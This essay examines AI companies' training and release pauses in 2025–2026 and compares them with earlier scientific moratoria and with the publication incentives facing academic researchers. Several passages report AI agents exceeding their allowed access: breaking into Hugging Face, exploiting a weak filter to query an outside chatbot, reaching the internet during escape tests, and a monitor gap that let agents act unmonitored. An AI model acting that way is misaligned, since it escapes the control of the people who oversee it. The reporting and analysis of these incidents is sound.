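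In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run, to allow more safety tests. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. Earlier that day the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released its own open model, Kimi K2. OpenAI released its model in August.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for longer. In April 2026 it gave a preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, as Tech Trenches reports. This delay is easier to confirm than most, because outsiders used the model before its general release and METR tested an early version in March. Despite the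 limited release, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. The company could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra income that a better model would have brought. Most of what outsiders know about the shelved model's behaviour comes from OpenAI.

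### Anthropic's promise to pause

Decisions like these depend on who is in charge at the time and how strong the competition is. Anthropic tried to commit itself in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels inspired by the rules for biological laboratories. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be unreliable or no more detailed than those found by a web search. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make such a weapon. If a model reached level 3, Anthropic would have to add safeguards, and if it couldn't do so immediately, weaken the model or postpone its release.

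Anthropic changed some of these rules as its models approached the higher levels. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4, and the warning signs it would test for, by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the tests for warning signs were still missing. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for level 4.

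In February 2026 Anthropic went much further and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). With such a lead, it would delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had that lead.

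A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that is barely ahead can't give the world much more time by stopping. But under the new policy, the longest delay Anthropic has to accept depends on its lead over competitors, not the danger. With a two-month lead, it would have to wait at most two months, even if its safeguards needed a year. The policy therefore requires the least in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is and whether its safety argument is strong enough.

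It acted more cautiously in 2026 than this suggests. It began holding back Mythos in the same month that it dropped the pledge. A company can therefore be more or less cautious than its written promises imply.

### The training pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Most of the earlier delays affected finished models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company also interrupted training. On 20 July it shut down its training container service, which runs programs in separate compartments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that some training later resumed. OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

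OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rest of the pause. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, and checked each kind of work before letting it restart. OpenAI later stressed that the pause "did not halt all research".

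Meanwhile, the company was preparing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the most serious level of cyber capability in its safety policy. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement, the company began releasing the model to selected customers, with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

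OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish a total. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model use being monitored. If a fifth of the company's computing went on monitored use, the monitors would need another 4 per cent. That is about as much computing as the company would lose by shutting everything down for two weeks a year, and it has to keep running the monitors after the pause ends.

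Anthropic also interrupted some work that summer, after its models reached real computer systems during security tests. A testing partner had left internet access on by mistake. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that this involved four models, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic stopped some pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in the environments it considered riskier. It found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight, but outsiders could not check how much training had stopped.

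OpenAI had to pause again in September. An internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, and it exploited a weak filter on internet address lookups to query an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an expected automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. This was much slower than OpenAI had intended, since it had written in August that staff should stop the activity if they could not clear one of its most serious alerts within 30 minutes.

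OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped their compartments, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Researchers had given the agents code and hints, so the exercise doesn't measure how often an unaided agent would escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems.

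These repairs are the most concrete safety benefit reported from a pause. OpenAI could perhaps have run the same tests without stopping its training, but then its models might have used the holes before anyone closed them. It is still unclear how much safer the company became, because the total number of holes is unknown. If the agents found ten and OpenAI closed them all, that would remove almost all of the danger if there were eleven, but very little if there were a thousand.

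OpenAI itself judged the protections good enough to resume, and it accepts that future models may find other gaps. METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards. Neither had verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

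### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

OpenAI stopped its training after something had gone wrong, while Anthropic describes its delay as a precaution. Anthropic wanted better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, along with several other measures.

| Measure | Extent | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining of the next model | From November to January, at least 6 weeks | Smaller research projects |
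| Wait before a new frontier model helps to improve its successors | 14 days | Safety and security research, and capability research with older models |
| Transfer of technical staff to safety and security work | Dozens of people | Capability work by the remaining staff |
| Holds on new frontier models | Later full internal use of one model, and a pause in general releases | Sale of models already on the market |

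Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* describes the last of these measures. Delaying internal use is unusual because it also restricts Anthropic's own engineers, who normally keep using a model while the public waits. Anthropic is also holding back some newer models from general release until it has better classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts to misuse a model.

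The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

Amodei also said that, thanks in part to the delay to pretraining, more of Anthropic's staff now worked on security and monitoring, and the company had repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. That number means little without knowing how serious the flaws were, because one that let a thief copy the model could matter more than thousands of outdated programs on office laptops.

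Customers would hardly have noticed any slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for pacing, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month the next model's pretraining should have begun. Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training.

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest American competitor by three months, six weeks would be almost half of that lead. It would be 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese companies.

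Progress at Anthropic has also sped up. METR studied the company from inside between August and October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true rate could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. At double the speed, losing six weeks would mean losing about as much progress as Anthropic made in twelve weeks a year earlier.

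But other research continues, so Lifland estimated the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at only a few days. The delay probably hurt Anthropic, though much less than the calendar time lost would suggest. The company won't know how much less until it has trained the model and seen what its competitors have by then.

### What investors knew, and why the shares rose

Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. It said it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect its models against theft. It warned that such measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and delay revenue. In November Amodei gave a second reason for the delay, the quality of the model's alignment. The second reason matters when judging the company's motives, because even a company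 that cared only about profit would want to protect its most valuable product from theft.

The warning was one of many in the filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the filing mentions catastrophic risks to humanity and the possibility that Anthropic will develop new models too quickly to evaluate them properly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi nevertheless thought the company was playing down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own, apart from admitting evaluators. If he is right, the delay to pretraining is a small exception to the company's general position.

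Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to close at $106.45 on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors had already known about the delay for five weeks and had other reasons to buy, so the rise does not show that they approved of it.

MSCI, which compiles share indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy those indexes then have to buy the shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The shares were up by about 7 per cent in the morning, so more than half of the rise came later in the day. That fits with funds buying near the close, but it doesn't prove that they caused the rise. Joining an index doesn't guarantee that shares will rise. SpaceX shares fell by nearly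 7 per cent on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

An analyst had also estimated that Anthropic's annualised revenue could approach $89 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists this estimate and the MSCI purchases as good news for the shares and the training delay as bad news. The alert is machine-written, so its judgement shouldn't carry much weight, but it shows what investors were reading.

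The price was also unusually easy to move. Only about 6 per cent of the company's shares were on sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*. Investors traded about 376 million shares on 30 November, more than a third as many as Anthropic had sold in its offering. The price had fallen below the original $83 only the week before.

The rise suggests that the announcement didn't frighten investors badly, or that other news outweighed their fears. It can't show that restraint is profitable. Even if investors had bought the shares because of the delay, they would have been judging Anthropic's future profits, not whether its next model would be safe.

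### Can anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to continue. The company's warnings about AI in 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or financing event. Tech Trenches suggests that this was marketing, but acknowledges having no proof that the timing was deliberate.

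The timing is weak evidence. If a company has nine evenly spaced launches or financing events in a year, about half of all days fall within ten days of one, so many of its warnings would come that close to an event by chance.

The missing date is a better objection. One reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. In that case, Anthropic would have given up almost nothing by delaying. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Anthropic would also face legal trouble if it had invented the delay in its prospectus, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that the company rescheduled something.

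So we can be fairly confident that there was a delay, but much less confident that it lasted exactly six weeks. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit could compare the company's earlier training plans with what its computers did. They could also check whether the 14-day rule was followed, using a record of every job that used the new model, though Anthropic has not promised to publish one. The value of these checks would depend heavily on what the evaluators were allowed to report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its study of the company.

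Amodei's defenders reply that the delay used up a meaningful part of a short lead. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the delay was only for show, since a company that wanted only publicity would look for a way to get it without giving up so much time. But it doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic sets its own standard, because a company can delay for a long time and still resume before its system is safe.

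Critics also can't infer insincerity from the fact that Anthropic did not wait longer. In an example RogerDearnaley, a reader, gave on LessWrong, Anthropic thinks that powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well in its own hands and only a 60 per cent chance in a competitor's. Stopping alone would then seem unwise even to someone who is very worried. A sincere company in a close race would be expected to delay only briefly, but so would a company that wanted to look careful without giving up much. Moving dozens of technical staff to safety work is some evidence of sincerity, because the company continues to forgo their other work and the move does less to protect its property than better security would.

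### Have rivals followed?

Competitors have copied some kinds of restraint. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other leading companies wrote similar voluntary policies. OpenAI quickly matched a promise to admit outside evaluators. A few months after Anthropic limited access to Mythos, OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cyber abilities. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic in that case, or the two companies may have faced the same danger and chosen the same response.

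Examples of a company that stopped training because a competitor had done so are harder to find. OpenAI's pauses followed its own security failures. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's measures, OpenAI asked every frontier developer to promise not to sacrifice human control to build superintelligence. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI named no threshold, no date and no body to enforce the promise.

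OpenAI's pauses made Anthropic's delay less risky. They lasted 25 days in total, while Anthropic's delay lasted at least 42. If each company had lost all of that time, Anthropic would have lost only about two and a half weeks relative to OpenAI, although neither company stopped everything. Google and the Chinese developers announced no comparable pause, so Anthropic could still lose ground to them. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, a smaller lead would also give the company less reason to wait next time.

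## What do moratoria in other sciences show?

In 1974 biologists in competing laboratories all stopped the same experiments, something AI companies have not yet done. Scientists in other fields have tried to hold back publications, funding or whole lines of research, with mixed results.

### Szilard and the fission papers, 1939–40

When the physicist Leo Szilard heard in January 1939 that chemists in Germany had split uranium, he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. He asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing results that might help to build one, though he didn't ask them to stop the research.

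*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes a plan in which physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to follow the majority. The editor of the *Physical Review* also joined. He handled nearly all important American physics papers, so he could have spotted anyone in America who broke the agreement.

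Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and also the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report had led them to think that Americans had already announced the main result. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and the Columbia group gave up and published too.

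A second attempt succeeded in June 1940, as German troops were defeating France. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee first, and within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on the subject. He promised authors that they would eventually get credit with the original dates. Szilard had also wanted extra pay for young physicists who couldn't make a name by publishing, but the government committee he approached did almost nothing.

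By then Fermi had agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant a reactor could use it. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Szilard's campaign is a better precedent for secrecy than for delay, because American physicists carried on with the research and built the bomb. An AI company could likewise hide its methods from competitors without slowing down.

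### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Researchers began telephoning the biochemist Paul Berg for materials, and he found that some had not thought about the dangers at all. Many planned to use *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so a harmful strain might spread from a laboratory worker to other people.

In July 1974, Berg, David Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into them (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). They acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that worthwhile research would have to wait, including some of their own. Baltimore, for example, set aside his polio studies,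 according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

The pause lasted about seven months, until a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, where AI researchers later drew up their own principles. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants, including 21 from the press. The participants disagreed so much about the risks that the meeting seemed likely to fail. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. The next day, the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume most of the work with safeguards.

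The safeguards matched containment to the estimated risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with air locks and showers. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines based on these safeguards in June 1976.

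Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Both helped organise the Asilomar conference, but their claim is plausible for open research, because a biologist who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment had to publish it. The moratorium provided no way to check for secret research, however. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the historian Cobb (2025) notes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a hidden biological weapons programme and that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved.

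The feared diseases never appeared. Berg and Singer report millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health, and the authorities relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". But a seven-month delay was worth accepting to check a danger that nobody could yet measure. Diabetics could use insulin from animals until engineered bacteria could make it.

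The good outcome doesn't show whether the safeguards would have worked against a real danger. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, thinks they would have helped somewhat, although the weakened bacteria proved hardier than scientists had believed. She is unsure whether the biologists would have accepted a much longer halt, since they badly wanted to continue and many thought science should not be restricted.

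Historians also disagree about whose interests the conference served. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, historian of science Luis Campos finds that people remember it as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of research, or a self-serving way to escape oversight. The last view has some support. Weeks before the meeting, Berg discovered that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

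The public became involved later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none led to restrictive national legislation.

### Dangerous viruses, 2014–17

Virologists sometimes make a virus more dangerous so they can learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories, some scientists called for a halt to the riskiest of these "gain-of-function" experiments. In October the White House paused new federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

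Researchers stood to lose grants and years of preparation, and they warned that the pause could delay vaccines. NIH exempted several projects. Officials could see what their own grants paid for, but they knew much less about work funded privately or from abroad.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals. Only a few projects went through it, and critics complained that the reviewers worked in secret. The pause did not settle the dispute. Scientists still argue about whether it should have covered NIH-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

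### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In 2015 scientists including Berg and Baltimore urged colleagues not to use new gene-editing tools to make changes in children that their descendants would inherit. An international summit that December called it irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. But the summit had no power to enforce this.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A few foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not publicly warned about them. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

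The appeal for restraint failed because one determined scientist could do the work in secret with a small team and a fertility clinic. But condemnation and prison may have discouraged imitators. In 2019 several scientists, including two pioneers of gene editing, called for a formal global moratorium, while others thought regulation would work better. Cobb notes that international summits, the latest in 2023, have come to oppose such editing and that it is illegal in most countries. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested, so researchers give up less by holding back than it might seem.

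### Mirror life, 2024 to the present

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, but life uses only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to eat it.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. They gave up an ambitious project and a possible source of useful drugs. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* explains that mirror bacteria could have produced mirror-image medicines in large quantities.

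The warning came unusually early. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists think the technology is more than ten years away. The signatories believed nobody was trying to build mirror bacteria, but WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says early work towards them has begun. The two claims may differ mostly in what they count as trying, because someone who makes a mirror enzyme for a drug may also be making a part that a mirror bacterium would need.

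The main dispute now is whether to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms. University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a poll of people at a meeting on the subject, in which 27 per cent wanted a prohibition, 31 per cent opposed one and 42 per cent were unsure. But 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with a code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, and leaving rules on the underlying technologies for later. According to ECOticias, two philanthropic funders have already said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. It is too early to judge whether any of this has prevented harm.

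### Thalidomide and golden rice

In the best-known case of caution preventing harm, one official delayed a drug without a moratorium. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had 60 days to object before the company could start selling it. She found the evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more for over a year, and each request restarted the 60 days. By then doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but officials counted only 17 in the United States, including some whose mothers had taken samples the company had given to doctors. Later investigators think the true American number was higher.

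Asking for good evidence can prevent harms that nobody has thought of yet. Kelsey was worried at first about nerve damage and only later asked about pregnancy, so some people call the American escape from thalidomide lucky. An AI regulator would also often have to ask for evidence before anyone had thought of the harms it might prevent.

The dispute is mostly about the law that followed in 1962, when Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman later argued that this had more than halved the number of new drugs without clearly improving their quality, and that patients had died waiting as a result. Others replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. But Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the older law, so any harm done by the new one doesn't count against her decision.

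People often cite golden rice as a case in which caution led to deaths. Its inventors announced it in 2000. The grain contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for farmers to grow, but a court there halted its cultivation in 2024. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay.

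That estimate treats the rice as available from the early 2000s, but the first version contained little beta-carotene. Researchers produced a much richer one only in 2005, and breeders afterwards had trouble matching the yields of ordinary rice. The researchers Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover therefore blame technical problems more than protesters. The inventors reply that regulation slowed the breeding too. Both sides may be partly right, but the delay caused by caution must have been shorter than the full 21 years.

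### Do societies turn down profitable technologies?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that valuable technologies are commonly slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, despite the frequent claim that nobody can stop them. Grace's examples include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. She notes that countries with quite different cultures have often become cautious about the same things without a treaty. Her most striking example is human genetic modification, which hardly anybody pursues even though it might make a country more competitive.

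Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

The penicillin example is weak evidence about AI. Drug companies neglected penicillin because they had not recognised its value, whereas investors have already put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Grace's list also consists of informal guesses, and several technologies on it spread widely anyway. For example, farmers in many countries grow genetically modified crops.

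But people who want to delay AI need to show only that societies sometimes slow technologies down, not that they give them up for good, and Grace is right that they sometimes do. We can't tell from her list how often the slowing was wise. It includes strep A vaccines, for which the FDA banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. There is still no licensed vaccine, so the ban probably caused only a fraction of those deaths, but it may have set the research back by decades.

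### How well the comparison fits AI

| Case | Commercial value at the time | Who had to cooperate | How a breach would come to light | Safe procedure when the pause began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Nuclear power, years away | A few laboratories and journals | In print | Not needed, since research continued |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Promising, but no products | Laboratories in many countries | Publications and requests for materials | Within months |
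| Dangerous viruses, 2014 | Very little | Mostly federally funded laboratories | Grant records | High-security laboratories, but scientists disputed their safety |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Some, for fertility clinics | Any capable clinic | Perhaps only after a birth | None |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Possible drugs | A small field and its funders | Publications and funding | None, so the scientists oppose building them |
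| Frontier AI, 2026 | Tens of billions of dollars a year | A few leading companies, mainly American and Chinese | Partly through large data centres | Partial containment, no proven method of alignment |

AI fits the precedents worst on commercial value. The biologists of 1974 had no customers for their experiments, while Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by October 2026. Cobb thinks people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and gives AI as an example of acting too late. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is a good counterexample, because the drug was already a commercial success in Europe. But she had the legal power to keep it off the American market. Her case makes a legal limit on AI look more realistic than a voluntary pause, in which each company would have to bear its own losses.

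A few frontier AI companies should find it easier to agree on a pause than biologists in dozens of laboratories did. But Joliot's refusal alone defeated Szilard's first plan, and an AI pause would need the consent of rivals in two countries that distrust each other. It would also have to last so long that smaller developers would start to catch up.

A breach of an AI pause might be harder to notice than a breach of the 1974 moratorium. Biologists gained little from experiments they could not publish, but a company can use an unpublished model to write software or train its successor. Large training runs need huge amounts of computing power and electricity, which inspectors could monitor. Research on better methods needs much less, so companies could hide it more easily, as He Jiankui hid his work on embryos.

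The Asilomar biologists also had a great advantage, because they could resume work before knowing how dangerous each new organism was. They could put it in a sealed room, use weakened bacteria and learn more as they went. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 was similar, because its engineers could find holes in their test environments and close them. But a pause meant to last until developers can align a system more capable than its testers has no obvious end, since nobody yet knows how to do that or how long it would take to learn.

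## How do publication, funding and tenure affect what academic AI researchers do?

A university researcher who decides on her own to hold back an AI result risks losing credit for it, because someone else may publish it the next month. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 all stopped at the same time, so none of them fell behind the others.

In the United States, a new assistant professor usually has about six years to earn *tenure*, a post she can normally keep until she retires. If the university turns her down, she has to leave. The people who decide often work in other fields and can't easily judge her research, so they look at how many papers she has published, how often other researchers cite them and how much grant money she has won.

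Publication, funding and tenure decisions favour work that gives quick results. An AI researcher can often find out within days whether a new training method raises a model's score on a standard test. Finding out whether people will still be able to correct a model as it becomes more capable may take years, and the answer may still be unclear.

Suppose a researcher has five years before a tenure committee reviews her record. A project to raise an AI model's test scores takes six months and has an 80 per cent chance of producing a good paper, so she can finish ten and expect eight good papers. A safety project takes four years and has a 30 per cent chance of success. If she chooses the safety project, she will probably have very little to show the committee, even if success would be worth more to the world than all eight papers. It would be better for her career to leave the safety project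 until she has tenure, but that would be too late if dangerous AI is five years away.

Deciding not to publish hurts a researcher's career even more. If she discovers how to strip the safeguards from a model and tells nobody, her record looks the same as if she had discovered nothing.

### A race to publish

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) models the choice between publishing a result now and improving it first. Two researchers each have a breakthrough at some random time and keep it secret while they develop it. Whoever publishes first gets all the credit. Neither knows whether the other has had the breakthrough yet, so a researcher who keeps working improves the paper but risks losing the credit. Charles Darwin faced this choice in 1858, when he learned that Alfred Russel Wallace had also reached the theory of natural selection. He had wanted to publish a full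 account but settled for a short sketch.

A simple version shows how strong the pressure can be. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that after *t* years of further work a result is worth 1 − e^(−*t*), so its value rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. A rival publishes the same result at a rate of *h* a year, so the researcher is still first after *t* years with probability e^(−*ht*). Her expected reward is

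e^(−*ht*) · (1 − e^(−*t*)).

She should keep working as long as the result's value is growing at a proportional rate above *h*. The two rates are equal when e^(−*t*)/(1 − e^(−*t*)) = *h*, so the best moment to publish is

*t* = ln(1 + 1/*h*).

| Rival's average time to publish | *h* | Best time to publish | Share of full value reached | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1 | 2.4 years | 91% | 79% |
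| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.1 years | 67% | 58% |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.4 years | 33% | 44% |

A researcher facing the fastest rival publishes after about five months, when the work has reached a third of its potential, and still loses more than half the time.

The example optimistically assumes that all careful work adds to her reward. Tests of whether a method could help criminals may earn her no citations. If so, she has no career reason to run them, even without a rival.

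In a more extreme example from Bobtcheff and colleagues, a researcher with no competitor would develop an idea for almost 14 years if it gained 5 per cent in value a year and she discounted future rewards by 10 per cent. If she had a competitor and each of them took a year on average to have the breakthrough, she would publish after 11 months.

They also find that researchers rush more when everyone gets better at having ideas, and less when everyone gets better at developing them. By that logic, AI tools that suggest ideas would make hasty work more common, while tools that speed up careful testing might make it less common.

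In one version of their model, assistant professors spend longer on a paper before submitting it than tenured colleagues do, because they are in a hurry to publish and a more polished paper gets through peer review faster. This probably matters less in AI, where the main conferences review papers on a fixed timetable and authors often post their work online before any review.

### Evidence from other sciences

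The best studies of these incentives come from biology and from universities in general. None examined how AI researchers choose between capability and safety research, so they can show only that scientists respond to such incentives.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a shared database that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Scientists finished structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations over two months faster than those at the 10th, and the faster structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

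Because important proteins might simply be harder to solve, Hill and Stein compared most scientists with federally funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures and who care less about publishing. Quality also fell with importance in those groups, but much less steeply. The difference suggests that competition cuts the time scientists take to finish the most promising structures by over four months, or about 20 per cent, and lowers the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

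They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having some early results. Those told that another team was probably doing the same work expected to submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were probably alone. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, with a score 3.4 per cent lower. That drop is small compared with the six months saved, but scientists may be reluctant to admit how many checks they would skip. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found a similar rush in other sciences, from ecology to social psychology. It did not include computer science, and fewer than one in ten of the researchers contacted completed it.

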